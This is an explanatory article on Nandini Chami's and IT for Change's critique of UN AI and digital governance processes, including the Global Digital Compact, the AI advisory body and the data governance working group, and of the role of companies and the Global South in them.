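# Nandini Chami's critique of UN AI governance and the place of the Global South in it

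## Who is Nandini Chami, and which UN processes does she criticise?

Nandini Chami is a researcher and policy advocate who works on digital rights, economic development and gender. She is deputy director of IT for Change, a non-profit in Bengaluru, India. Since the early 2020s she has argued, mostly in joint work with the organisation's executive director, Anita Gurumurthy, that the United Nations gives large companies too much influence, and developing countries too little, in its discussions of digital technology and artificial intelligence.

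According to IT for Change's *ITfC Leadership Team*, Chami holds a master's degree in community development from the Tata Institute of Social Sciences in Mumbai, and her job includes supporting Prakriye, a field centre whose staff train women's rights groups in digital tools and teach rural adolescent girls. Her writing on AI accordingly focuses on ownership, labour and public finance, and rarely on how the models work.

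She and her colleagues also take part in UN processes. According to platform.coop's *Nandini Chami*, IT for Change has special consultative status with the UN Economic and Social Council. This status lets a non-governmental organisation attend many UN meetings and submit statements. Gurumurthy sits on a UN working group on data governance. IT for Change also belongs to the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition that is strongest in the Global South, meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023), Chami helped to organise a session for the coalition at a UN meeting in Kyoto in October 2023, when its other members included Oxfam International, the trade union federation Public Services International and the Third World Network.

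Chami argues that UN bodies invite companies to discuss digital policy alongside governments without setting clear rules on who may speak for whom or how to settle conflicts between a company's interest and the public's. The richest firms, most of them American, then shape the agenda. In a statement published by the web magazine Bot Populi (2024), Chami calls the result the "capture of normative and regulatory spaces by powerful Big Tech actors". She says developing countries end up supplying data and buying finished products, while the agreements that should help them rely on private investment and voluntary promises. Chami and Gurumurthy want governments to make the decisions openly, with a formal way for citizens' groups to help set the agenda and binding duties for companies. They want a stronger UN, unlike critics who want it to stay out of digital policy.

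### Multistakeholder and multilateral

In a *multistakeholder* process, companies, civil society and technical experts take part in policy-making alongside governments. Governments may also consult others in a *multilateral* process, but they make the decisions themselves.

Chami's session in Kyoto is a fair example of the first. She spoke in the same three-hour roundtable as the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology and a cyber ambassador from the German foreign ministry. The organisers gave each speaker six or seven minutes, regardless of office, and a company could have sent someone on the same terms. The meeting closed with a non-binding call to action. By contrast, governments negotiated the wording of the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement that the session discussed, and they alone adopted it. Companies and campaigners sent in their views.

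Most UN processes mix multilateral and multistakeholder approaches, and disputes are usually about the balance between them. In an April 2025 South Centre policy brief, Aishwarya Narayanan reports that developed countries pushed for a multistakeholder approach during the Compact negotiations, while developing countries wanted a multilateral one with the UN at its centre. The South Centre is an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Chami's position on this point is close to the one many Global South governments took in the negotiations.

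### The World Summit and the Internet Governance Forum

The processes she criticises go back to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The second meeting produced the Tunis Agenda, a statement by governments on how countries should manage the internet together. Both sides of the later argument can quote it, because governments reaffirmed that policy authority over internet-related public issues "is the sovereign right of States" and, two paragraphs later, called for a multistakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels". The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, publishes the text.

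The Tunis Agenda provided for *enhanced cooperation* and an Internet Governance Forum. Enhanced cooperation was a plan for governments to develop internet-related public policy on an equal footing, but they never agreed on how to carry it out. The Forum is a yearly meeting open to governments, companies, civil society and technical experts, which the Secretary-General was to convene in 2006. Participants may discuss any public policy question about the internet, exchange good practice and, "where appropriate", make recommendations, but they cannot decide anything. Governments specified in Tunis that the Forum would be non-binding, have no oversight function and replace no existing institution.

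The General Assembly nevertheless made the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) "a permanent forum of the United Nations" in December 2025, at the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). The Internet Governance Project's *WSIS+20 the UN swallows the IGF* (2025) calls that phrase the only notable thing in the outcome. The wider WSIS process will run for at least ten more years.

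### The AI advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

Two newer processes ran side by side from 2023 and met in September 2024.

The Compact is the older of the two. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed it in his September 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*, and followed with a policy brief in May 2023. Diplomats from Sweden and Zambia, which had replaced Rwanda, led the talks. The first draft, known as the Zero Draft, appeared in April 2024, and the text was in its fourth revision by late August. Narayanan describes tense rounds that ran into the last days before the summit; the final draft failed a "silence procedure", in which a text goes forward only if no government objects by a deadline. The General Assembly still adopted the Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future.

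The Compact's five objectives are to close digital divides, widen the benefits of the digital economy, protect human rights online, improve the governance of data and strengthen the international governance of AI. It does not legally bind member states, and Narayanan reports that within months of its adoption some were reluctant to repeat its wording in other UN resolutions. Companies and other organisations can also endorse the Compact voluntarily, and 315 had done so by the end of 2024.

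The AI advisory body was smaller and more temporary. The Secretary-General formed it in October 2023 to analyse the international governance of AI and recommend improvements. The United Nations' *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* describes a plan for up to 32 experts from government, the private sector and civil society. The experts had no power to adopt rules or oblige a government to respond. The body published an interim report in December 2023. According to eTrade for all's *Interim Report*, it took written comments until 31 March 2024 through a form that the organisers offered only in English, apologising for limited time and resources. It also held sessions with invited specialists between March and June.

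Their final report came out in September 2024, the same month as the Compact. It made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an AI standards exchange, a network to develop countries' capacity, a global fund, a data framework and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. In the Compact, governments committed to the first two and asked the Secretary-General for voluntary finance options that would take the proposed fund into account.

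### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments took almost another year to settle what the panel and the dialogue would be. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and on 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both bodies to civilian uses of AI.

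The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General picks candidates from an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not join. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. Each year the Panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and issues a summary report. The resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members may describe a danger but not tell governments which law to pass.

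The Global Dialogue is open to all governments and to "all relevant stakeholders". It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and first met on 6 and 7 July 2026. Participants hear the Panel's findings and discuss subjects such as safety, human rights, open-source models and the gap in computing capacity between countries. Two co-chairs, again one from each group of countries, write a summary. The United Nations wrote on an earlier page about the Dialogue that, for the first time, "every country has a seat at the table of AI". Every country can attend, but as at the Internet Governance Forum, participants have no power to adopt rules.

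Neither body has a significant budget of its own. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support them within existing resources, and encouraged states, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary contributions, which donors must disclose. Some of that money is meant to pay for travel by delegates from developing countries.

The second Dialogue, in 2027, will be closer to a negotiation. It meets in New York on 3 and 4 May, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs must also consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. Their results will go into the high-level review of the Compact, during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At the review, governments will assess progress on the Compact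 and may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. The review is the next scheduled chance to change either body's powers.

### Who signed what

Chami has written about most of these processes, usually with co-authors, and IT for Change has published important texts on AI that she did not sign. Her main essays follow the Compact from proposal to adoption. Gurumurthy and Chami (2023), in *Global Digital Compact*, set out their demands before any draft existed. The publishers launched the collection containing this essay in May 2023, at an event where both women were due to speak (Global Policy Forum, *Report launch*, 2023). A commentary on the first draft, which the South Centre (2024) published as the view of its four authors rather than of the Centre, both praised and criticised the draft. By August, the tone was harsher, and Gurumurthy and Chami (2024),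 in *Global Digital Compact*, accused the negotiators of returning to a failed free-market model. After the adoption, they wrote an essay for Bot Populi on what civil society should do next, and Gurumurthy and Chami, in *The Global Digital Compact*, criticised the final text on gender.

The response to the AI advisory body has different authors. In March 2024 IT for Change sent comments on the body's interim report, asking for a rights-based approach and closer attention to ecological harm. Six of its staff signed the comments, and Chami was not one of them. The advisory body then invited Gurumurthy to two of its specialist sessions. IT for Change's *Gender Critique of UN AI Advisory Body's Report* (2024) describes her submission for the first. She wrote for the second with Merrin Muhammed Ashraf, a research associate, according to IT for Change's *Data Considerations for the UN AI Advisory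 Body's Report* (2024).

| Date | Text | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Essay on the planned Compact | Gurumurthy and Chami |
| March 2024 | IT for Change response to the AI advisory body's interim report | Six IT for Change authors, without Chami |
| 24 April 2024 | South Centre commentary on the Compact's first draft | Gurumurthy, Chami, Shreeja Sen and Merrin Muhammed Ashraf |
| May 2024 | IT for Change submission to the AI advisory body on gender | Gurumurthy |
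| May 2024 | IT for Change submission to the AI advisory body on data | Gurumurthy and Ashraf |
| August 2024 | Bot Populi statement on multistakeholder policy-making | Chami alone |
| August 2024 | Essay on the Compact's fourth revision | Gurumurthy and Chami |
| October 2024 | Bot Populi essay on the adopted Compact | Gurumurthy and Chami |

Chami is the sole named author of only one text, which is a single paragraph long. She wrote it as a member of the Global Digital Justice Forum, after 39 technologists warned the Secretary-General in an open letter that the draft Compact might centralise control of the internet. Her remarks in Kyoto are recorded in the organisers' summary, not word for word. Her detailed views appear only in essays she wrote with Gurumurthy, which don't show who contributed what.

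Chami may have contributed to the thinking behind IT for Change's May 2024 submission on data to the AI advisory body, although she did not sign it. The organisation's summary of the submission calls for controls on access to shared data, recognition of the communities that the data comes from, and a fair division of the benefits. Chami and Gurumurthy had made the same three demands, in much the same words, a year earlier in their essay on the planned Compact.

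## Why does Chami say multistakeholder processes favour companies?

Chami makes her case in most detail in two essays with Gurumurthy, from May 2023 and August 2024.

### The argument

Engineers manage the internet's addresses and protocols through open bodies that anyone can join, and network operators choose whether to adopt the results. In their August 2024 essay for Bot Populi, Gurumurthy and Chami object to applying this method to every digital question. Chami said again in a 2025 interview with Bot Populi that the method for managing "the address book of the internet" should not decide every later question about human rights, security or data flows. Rival firms all gain from a protocol that works, but some would lose from a strict privacy law or a duty to share the profits from data.

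Almost anyone can claim a stake in such questions. Gurumurthy and Chami want the UN to decide, issue by issue, which groups are relevant and whom each participant represents. They found no rules for this in the draft Compact, and no method for settling conflicts. Under the draft, two diplomats would draw up the Scientific Panel's terms through negotiations between governments, while consulting everyone else. If a company and a trade union asked for opposite things, the diplomats would have no guidance on whom to follow.

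Money also gives large companies an advantage. They can pay staff to follow every consultation, while many groups and even governments from developing countries struggle to attend. Gurumurthy and Chami doubted that voluntary donations, which the Compact proposed as the remedy at the Internet Governance Forum, would close that gap. In their 2023 essay, they predicted that open consultations on the Compact would end with "powerful corporations calling the shots".

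They call this approach "laissez-faire" multistakeholderism, after the economic doctrine that markets serve the public best when governments leave them alone. They think UN officials similarly expect open dialogue to produce agreement in the public interest. Chami said in the 2025 interview that nobody ever answers the question "how does dialogue lead to rule setting?" On her account, a company that likes the present situation can keep it without winning the argument, as long as the discussion continues without a decision.

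Luca Belli, a Brazilian law professor, raised the same problem at the Kyoto session in October 2023. He asked the Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, about safeguards against participants with a financial or political interest in sabotaging the Compact. According to the Internet Governance Forum's official captioning, Gill replied, "I think the good have to be more active," but did not suggest a procedure.

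### Who blocked enhanced cooperation?

The argument draws on the history of enhanced cooperation, the plan that governments left unfinished after the Tunis summit. The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), a body of governments, set up two working groups to carry it out, but both ended without agreement.

In the South Centre commentary of April 2024, Chami and three colleagues blame the United States and its digital companies, which they say "systematically blocked any attempt" to move forward. By their account, the Americans maintained that the Internet Governance Forum was itself the place to work out enhanced cooperation. Since the Forum can only hold discussions, accepting this meant giving up the idea of a separate process in which governments would make policy. The August 2024 essay adds that the lack of international rules let powerful countries choose the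 venue that suited them. Until late 2023, for example, the United States treated data governance as a matter for trade talks.

The evidence for deliberate obstruction is thin. In the 2023 essay Gurumurthy and Chami cite an article by Parminder Jeet Singh, which IT for Change hosts on its website, and an earlier article of their own. Neither is an official record of who objected to which proposal. By August 2024 Gurumurthy and Chami were more careful, and attributed to "some commentators" the view that failure suited American strategic interests.

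Other explanations are possible. The Tunis Agenda gave each side wording to quote, so each could claim to be defending the agreed text. A working group that seeks consensus can also fail because a few governments disagree, regardless of what companies do. In Narayanan's account of the Compact negotiations, developed countries in general, not only the United States, pushed for multistakeholder processes. These explanations don't absolve the United States, but they leave a smaller role for companies.

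In Kyoto, Chami asked Gill how the Compact would deal with unfinished business from the World Summit, particularly enhanced cooperation. Gill talked about problems that negotiators had not foreseen in 2005, such as disinformation on large social media platforms, and about adjusting the mandates of existing forums. He did not mention enhanced cooperation. At a large UN conference in 2025 preparing for the summit's 20-year review, Chami counted one session on the topic. She hoped the review would commit the Commission to examining progress and unresolved policy questions every year. According to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20*, governments settled in December 2025 for a progress report every two years, which the Secretary-General will submit through the Commission.

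### Vaccines, extremist content and a count of initiatives

Gurumurthy and Chami use three further pieces of evidence, and all of them are weaker than the conclusion they are meant to support.

Gurumurthy and Chami say that powerful countries and large technology companies have dominated global multistakeholder initiatives on digital policy. They cite a count by the researchers Mary Ann Manahan and Madhuresh Kumar, who found more than 21 such initiatives since the turn of the millennium. The count shows that the format has spread, but showing who controlled the initiatives would require comparing what companies asked for with what each initiative adopted, which the essay doesn't do.

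They cite COVAX, the international scheme for supplying COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, as a warning. They argue that relying on this partnership left patent rules untouched and helped drug companies keep vaccines scarce. But governments wrote the international patent rules at the World Trade Organization, where companies have no vote. COVAX is a fair example of how a partnership can work around a company's privileges without challenging them, but it does not show that governments negotiating among themselves would have done better. Chami herself said in 2025 that critics like her do not want digital policy to resemble the World Trade Organization, where outsiders may not even know which text is under negotiation.

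The 2023 essay also mentions the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and technology companies to remove terrorist and violent extremist content. It followed the livestreamed attack on two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. Gurumurthy and Chami write that the experience "demonstrates the inefficacy" of multistakeholder approaches to hate and extreme speech. Their only source is a policy brief from August 2020, little more than a year after the Call began, which is too early to judge the whole effort. They also do not compare the Call with any binding scheme.

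Better evidence comes from supporters of the multistakeholder model. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) reviewed the series of international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain. They describe a "participation paradox" in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak but largely exclude it from setting agendas and making decisions. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 400 experts attended one multistakeholder side event, but civil society could not get in on the day the Indian prime minister addressed heads of state and senior executives.

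Hickok and colleagues want to repair the model with clear procedures for using outside contributions, a permanent coordinating body and a way to track promises. Their account supports Chami's point that participants can be present without having influence. It lends less support to her preference for government control, because the host government decided who could attend.

### The technologists' letter

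In July 2024 a group of engineers including Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and Vint Cerf, one of the internet's pioneers, made nearly the opposite complaint about the Compact. *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024) warned that some proposals for the Compact "can be read to mandate more centralized governance". The engineers wrote that the internet has no centre of control, because each network takes part for its own reasons, and that this is an essential property of the system. They said that open, voluntary bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force had kept it working for decades.

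The signatories' second objection was that governments were negotiating the Compact among themselves, while everyone else, including the bodies that write technical standards, had "only weak ways to participate". They feared that a document written by governments alone would be out of touch with the internet as people use it. They did not oppose all regulation, and accepted that technical design cannot by itself deal with abuse, misinformation or inequality. But they did not identify the proposals that worried them, which makes their charge of centralisation hard to check.

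Imad Payande went further in CircleID's *UN's Global Digital Compact*. He argued that a shift of power to governments could encourage censorship and surveillance, and help states such as Russia and China that want a more controlled internet. He expected small businesses to suffer most from conflicting national rules, since large technology companies can afford lawyers and lobbyists. Chami says little in her essays about the danger of government censorship and surveillance, although in the 2023 essay she does ask for a digital human rights treaty that would protect people from "state excess" as well as from companies.

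The Global Digital Justice Forum replied in August 2024. The coalition praised the engineers' "enormous work" and said it was vital for them to take part in the Compact process, but rejected their picture of a successful system under threat. According to Bot Populi's *The Imperatives of Digital Governance Today*, the coalition answered that the existing arrangements had entrenched large companies' control over a once-open internet, and that the Compact was a much-needed agreement between governments. The reply was a coalition text, but IT for Change helped produce it as the coalition's secretariat, a role described in IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum's rejoinder to the Open Letter*. Chami's signed paragraph on "laissez-faire multistakeholderism" appeared separately.

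On 19 August, a few days after the reply, Cerf co-signed a letter endorsing the Compact's third revision and its main proposals on internet governance. Bot Populi presents this as a retreat. It may have been, but Cerf signed the July letter in a personal capacity and the August letter as chair of the Internet Governance Forum's leadership panel, and in August he was endorsing a particular draft.

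Much of the quarrel comes from the two sides talking about different things. The engineers were defending the way people run protocols and addresses, and their success is weak evidence about who should write rules for AI or data markets. Chami makes that distinction herself, but her side has not always kept to it. In a 2023 essay, she and Gurumurthy suggested that the ITU or a new UN body might oversee "the technical governance of the Internet". Its readers could reasonably have shared the engineers' worry, even if the Compact contained no such proposal.

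The two camps also make a similar complaint about consultations. Chami says nobody explains what happens to the views they collect. In a joint statement published by CIRA, which runs Canada's .ca domain, internet technical organisations asked for a "clear indication" of how their contributions had affected the Compact. These organisations conclude that governments should share more of the process, whereas Chami wants governments to decide, under rules that oblige them to consult and give reasons.

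### Civil society's own seat

Multistakeholder processes also gave groups such as IT for Change a way into international meetings. Bot Populi's interviewer asked Chami in 2025 how she reconciled this with her criticism.

Chami answered that people confuse the demand for civil society to be included with the demand for all participants to have an "equal footing", which gives a company the same standing as a government or a citizens' group. Everyone agrees, she said, that civil society should be present and heard by governments, and campaigners can ask for that directly without also asking for equal footing. She objected to meetings that celebrate companies' presence and ignore the conflict between making a profit and serving the public, but said she was not calling for companies to be removed from UN events.

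She also conceded that companies influence negotiations between governments. During work on the international tobacco treaty, she said, companies came in "under other hats", posing as civil society or philanthropy, and took up civil society's space. She sees an additional fault in digital processes, where something actively prevents participants from putting rule-making on the agenda. This is the hardest part of her case to prove. If companies can also work through friendly governments and front organisations, giving governments the final decision will not be enough to keep companies out. Much depends on the rules about lobbying, disclosure and conflicts of interest, which either kind of process could adopt.

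Chami's position on multistakeholder processes has changed less than her tone. In 2023 she and Gurumurthy rejected outright "a compromised multistakeholderism" that puts companies in charge, but in the same sentence they asked for a structure through which citizens' groups could help set the agenda. The Global Digital Justice Forum did likewise in its *GDC submission*, rejecting the "equal footing" model and asking for a "strong and central role" for civil society. In 2025 Chami was still distinguishing civil society participation from the models she rejected.

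Chami has become less critical of the institutions. In 2023 the essay dismissed the Internet Governance Forum as a "talk shop" with a pro-corporate outlook. In August 2024 she called it "a mixed bag", and in 2025 she said that such forums have value as places for dialogue. Her opinion of the Compact improved more. During the negotiations, she and Gurumurthy wrote that it gave them a sinking sense of déjà vu. A year later she called it one of the biggest positive developments in the field, partly because it had created a new working group on data governance.

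### The working group on data governance

That working group is a good test of the argument because Chami and Gurumurthy made a prediction about it before it existed. The Compact asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up the group to recommend principles for governing data, including how to share its benefits and move it across borders. In August 2024, Chami and Gurumurthy warned that large technology companies "may well claim" a legitimate stake in the discussions, since the Compact did not define who should represent whom.

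The Commission's bureau, its small steering committee, filled part of that gap. It invited applications under separate criteria for each type of participant and gave half of the 54 seats to governments. UNCTAD's *Working group on data governance at all levels* lists the other 27 members: eight from business, eight from civil society, seven academics and four from the technical community. Microsoft, the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, the online retailer Zalando, the consultancy APCO and the International Chamber of Commerce each have a seat. Gurumurthy has a civil society seat, but Chami is not a member of the group.

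Companies took about 15 per cent of the seats in the working group. In a November 2025 statement published by UNCTAD (2025), a vice-chair of the group called the membership a "balanced composition". Chami would judge that balance by what each member's presence allows them to do, as well as by the numbers. Business members obtained some responsibility for organising the work. Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance* describes four tracks, each with one leader from a government and one from outside government.

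| Track | Government co-leader | Non-government co-leader |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of data governance | Tanzania | Alejandro Saucedo, Zalando (business) |
| Interoperability between data systems | Indonesia | Renata Ávila, Open Knowledge Foundation (civil society) |
| Sharing the benefits of data | Brazil | Nick Ashton-Hart, APCO (business) |
| Data flows, including across borders | Ecuador | Wendy Hall (academia) |

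A business consultant therefore helps lead the track on sharing benefits, one of the subjects Chami cares about most. But all four government co-leaders are from developing countries, and Ávila had spoken in support of the Compact alongside Chami in 2024.

The clearest resistance in Digital Watch's account came from a government, the United States. At the first meeting, in May 2025, it opposed a reference to the UN's development goals. It wanted the group to share information and build skills rather than write universal principles. It also insisted that members agree by consensus even on summaries of their disagreements. In July, the members compromised. The group works by consensus, but the chair may add a balanced note on any point where members cannot agree. The US resistance fits Chami's claim that the United States obstructs international rules on data better than it fits her claim about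 companies, since the United States could have raised the same objections in a group made up only of governments.

The group's early documents included some of her concerns. In September 2025 the group discussed the secretariat's summaries of written contributions on each track. The summary on interoperability warned of greater market concentration, and the one on data flows mentioned power inequalities that can lead to "extractive" flows. Chami and Gurumurthy had raised both dangers in August 2024. In the 2025 interview Chami called the group "a golden opportunity" to bring together the economic and non-economic sides of data governance.

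IT for Change has since tried to influence the result from inside the process. In January 2026 its staff analysed the contributions to all four tracks and found the same conflicts in each, such as the one between free data flows and a country's control over its data. They argued in *Why a cross-track approach is necessary to steer the work* that treating the tracks separately would weaken the attention to development.

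The group has produced terms of reference, a work plan, the summaries and a first draft of its progress report. It has fallen behind the work plan, which scheduled the sixth meeting for April 2026. Members held that meeting on 18 and 19 June to discuss the draft, according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*. They were due to meet again on 4 and 5 November to continue preparing the report, according to UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*. The report is formally due at the Assembly's current session, which runs until September 2027.

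## What do Chami and IT for Change say the UN's texts leave out?

Clearer rules on who may speak for whom would address only part of Chami's criticism. She and her colleagues also object to the economic policies in the UN's texts, and most of their detailed objections concern the Compact.

Chami and three IT for Change colleagues initially liked a good deal of the first draft. In their South Centre commentary of April 2024, they welcomed its plan for a Scientific Panel, which they hoped would act as an early warning system, and a proposed UN service to advise governments and companies on human rights and technology. They wrote that a binding agreement on new rights in data and AI was unlikely soon, so they saw practical guidance as a constructive step.

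Chami and her co-authors' main complaint was that the drafters had ignored how few countries can build advanced digital technology. Companies from the United States and China accounted for about 90 per cent of the market value of the world's largest digital platforms. They also wanted governments to accept a duty to stop companies based in their territory from violating rights abroad. By August, when Gurumurthy and Chami wrote about the fourth revision, they found little to praise.

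### Private money for networks and computing

The negotiators expected private investors to pay for much of the missing infrastructure in developing countries. One method was *blended finance*, in which governments or charities fund part of a project to attract private investors. In their August 2024 essay for Bot Populi, Gurumurthy and Chami argue that this approach has already failed for internet access. They cite 2023 figures from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association.

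| Share of the world's population, 2023 | |
|---|---|
| No mobile broadband coverage | 5% |
| Covered, but not using mobile internet | 38% |

Most people who are offline, then, do have network coverage, and Gurumurthy and Chami point above all to price as the obstacle. The UN's Broadband Commission wants a gigabyte of mobile data to cost less than 2 per cent of average monthly income, and in 2023 more than half the countries of Sub-Saharan Africa had not met that target.

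The same figures also support the case for private finance. Commercial operators largely built and paid for the networks that now reach 95 per cent of humanity. If many people within reach of these networks are offline because of price, a government could subsidise phones and data without owning a network.

Gurumurthy and Chami add that the number of Africans who had network coverage but did not use it rose between 2014 and 2020, even as networks spread. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone in a newly covered district counts as a non-user until they sign up. Rapid building can therefore widen the gap for a while even if it is bringing people online.

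Gurumurthy and Chami's 2023 essay raises a stronger objection to the Compact's plan. They report that official development finance drew in about $50 billion a year of private money between 2018 and 2020, of which only $0.7 billion, less than 2 per cent, went to information and communications technology. The figure excludes what phone companies invest without such help, but it suggests that blended finance has done little for the sector so far.

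They think markets will do even worse at supplying computing power for AI. Only the largest companies can afford to keep upgrading their machines while also collecting data and hiring specialists. Research then shifts towards methods that need huge amounts of data and computing power, and smaller firms and universities drop out. This is a better argument for public money than the one about phones. A phone operator can make a profit from many poor customers who each pay a little, but a computing centre for university researchers may never pay for itself.

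After the Compact's adoption, Gurumurthy and Chami wrote that early drafts had hinted at commitments to finance infrastructure, while the final version "relies only on failed market mechanisms". Their objection holds in substance, though "only" is slightly overstated. The South Centre (2025) quotes a promise to "ensure the provision of the required means of implementation to developing countries", including money and training. But that passage names no sum or contributor, so a developing country could not use it to claim anything from anyone.

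### Who gains when data crosses borders?

The fourth revision called for "interoperable" mechanisms that would let data "flow with trust" between countries. Gurumurthy and Chami accept interoperability in its engineering sense, in which two hospitals' computers, for example, can read each other's records. They object to stretching the word to cover law and policy, where it means aligning countries' rules so that companies can move data across borders. They expect that governments will agree on a minimum standard for privacy and leave out the question of who profits.

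Their best example comes from genetics. Under the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement on biological resources, a country may control access to its plants and microbes and claim a share of the benefits from their use. Scientists now store genetic sequences in a network of public databases that offers everyone free, unrestricted and even anonymous access. A drug company can download a sequence, develop a product from it and patent the result. People can submit sequences without a background check, so the country of origin struggles to prove its claim. Free access has therefore weakened an existing benefit-sharing rule. Most commercial data, such as shopping records, has no equivalent of the Nagoya Protocol.

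*Data governance for equitable development* (Gurumurthy and Chami, 2024), a paper for a UN meeting in October 2024, sets out the wider economic argument. It cites a 2021 UNCTAD report which found that the United States and China had half of the world's largest data centres, 70 per cent of the top AI researchers and 94 per cent of recent funding for AI start-ups. Countries without these resources export raw data and then pay high prices for the products that foreign companies make from it.

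The figures show concentration, but they don't show that data flows caused it. Keeping data at home does not produce engineers or data centres, as Gurumurthy and Chami recognise when they call domestic capacity a precondition for benefiting from data. They want each country to decide, sector by sector, which flows serve its interests, and don't ask for a ban on transfers. They even object to pressure on African governments to copy the European Union's privacy law.

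There is a strong case for open data flows. The founders of the genetic databases wanted to promote open science, and researchers tracking an epidemic need sequences from other countries quickly. A small company in a small country may depend on foreign cloud storage and payment services that nobody would build for its home market alone. A government free to set its own rules can also keep data where the police can reach it. *Data flows with equity* (Gurumurthy, 2023) quotes even UNCTAD officials who worry about fairness as writing that data "need to flow across borders with agility", though not at the expense of security, privacy or equity.

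In the final text, governments left the dispute to the working group on data governance, which gave Chami's side a place on the agenda but no commitment. A month after the adoption, she and Gurumurthy repeated their objection in much the same words. Gurumurthy (2025) has since put the case to the group itself in *Sharing the Benefits of Data*, which credits Chami and three other colleagues with research support.

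### Data workers and the environment

Gurumurthy and Chami argue that the negotiators wrote the human rights section for people who use digital products and left out the people who make them. Workers in countries such as India, Kenya, the Philippines and Mexico label training data and screen harmful posts for companies including Meta and OpenAI. According to the August 2024 essay, these workers have no guaranteed minimum wage or other labour protection. The essay also describes environmental harm to people who may never use AI, caused by data centres' emissions and water use and by hazardous waste from making chips.

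Chami and IT for Change also want a positive right to share in the benefits of science. Protecting people from discrimination by AI systems does not help a country whose researchers cannot afford patented technology, or whose government has signed a trade agreement that stops it from inspecting a company's source code.

The final text changed little on this point. Gurumurthy and Chami found that it still focused on protecting users, and that for women working in AI supply chains it relied on appeals to corporate responsibility. They also complained that governments promised to act on violence against women but set no liabilities for companies that profit from misogynistic content. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* reports a commitment to train workers whose jobs automation changes, but a data labeller in Kenya needs better pay and conditions more than retraining.

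Negotiators could reply that labour standards belong at the International Labour Organization, where unions and employers already have seats, and that emissions belong in the climate talks. Gurumurthy and Chami want a non-binding digital agreement to cover a great deal. Still, the Compact deals with AI's benefits for the whole economy, so it is odd to consider AI's harms only to users.

The adopted wording may also cover more than they first thought. Governments promised to protect rights throughout the "lifecycle" of digital technologies, which arguably begins with the people who make them. By 2025 Chami was reading it this way herself. In Bot Populi's *Claiming the Zone of Productive Discomfort*, she called the Compact a starting point for extending human rights beyond "human rights online" to the full technology lifecycle.

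### Help with AI

The first draft offered developing countries help applying existing AI models to local data. Chami and her co-authors accepted in April 2024 that this might be sensible in the short run, since the dominant models came from American companies. But they wanted a longer-term plan for countries to build their own. In August, Gurumurthy and Chami complained that the fourth revision still offered help only with importing and customising models.

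They illustrate the risk with a Meta translation model that covered 200 languages, 54 of them African. It made many errors in Amharic, Tigrinya and two dialects of Twi, and the local organisations Lesan and Ghana NLP did better in these languages. But investors pulled back from local businesses after Meta announced its model. The comparison is too old to show who translates Amharic best today, but it still shows that a large company can discourage investment in local competitors by announcing a product before anyone has checked whether it works.

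The essay does not distinguish between different ways of importing a model. A team that downloads a model and changes it on its own machines is less dependent than one that pays for access to a company's service. This difference matters for countries that cannot afford to train a large model from scratch.

In the adopted Compact, governments promised technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". A company can therefore offer customers its product without sharing how to build it.

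### The verdict on the Compact

Gurumurthy and Chami gave different verdicts to different readers. In their essay on gender, they accused governments of leaving "the injustices of the digital economy intact". In a Bot Populi piece about what campaigners should do next, they regretted the weak safeguards for the most marginalised people but accepted that the Compact, "with all its imperfections, is here". They urged civil society to follow up on its promises. Chami's remarks in 2025 were much warmer and continued this second approach, although the gaps she had identified in the text remained.

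Other campaigners shared some of the criticism. In CIVICUS's *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights*, Peter Micek of the digital rights group Access Now also criticised the Compact as weak on the accountability of large technology companies. Signatories to a joint civil society statement published by ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation, asked for more concrete commitments. But they welcomed the Compact's support for multistakeholder participation, which Chami regards as one of its faults.

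### The AI advisory body

UN officials first proposed the AI advisory body in 2020, partly to deal with a problem that Chami also complains about. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence* says one of the body's purposes is to "address the lack of representation and inclusiveness in global discussions".

Chami's known signed comments on the plan date from 2023, before the body existed. In the May essay, she and Gurumurthy wrote that guidance from an advisory body would not be enough, and that the Compact should make respect for human rights mandatory in AI development, with penalties for companies. They and three colleagues made the same point in a brief for Bot Populi. They argued that large companies use their models across many countries "with impunity", and that advice to individual governments would not change this.

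The criticism of the body after the Secretary-General appointed it in October 2023 comes from Chami's colleagues, and she does not appear to have signed any of it.

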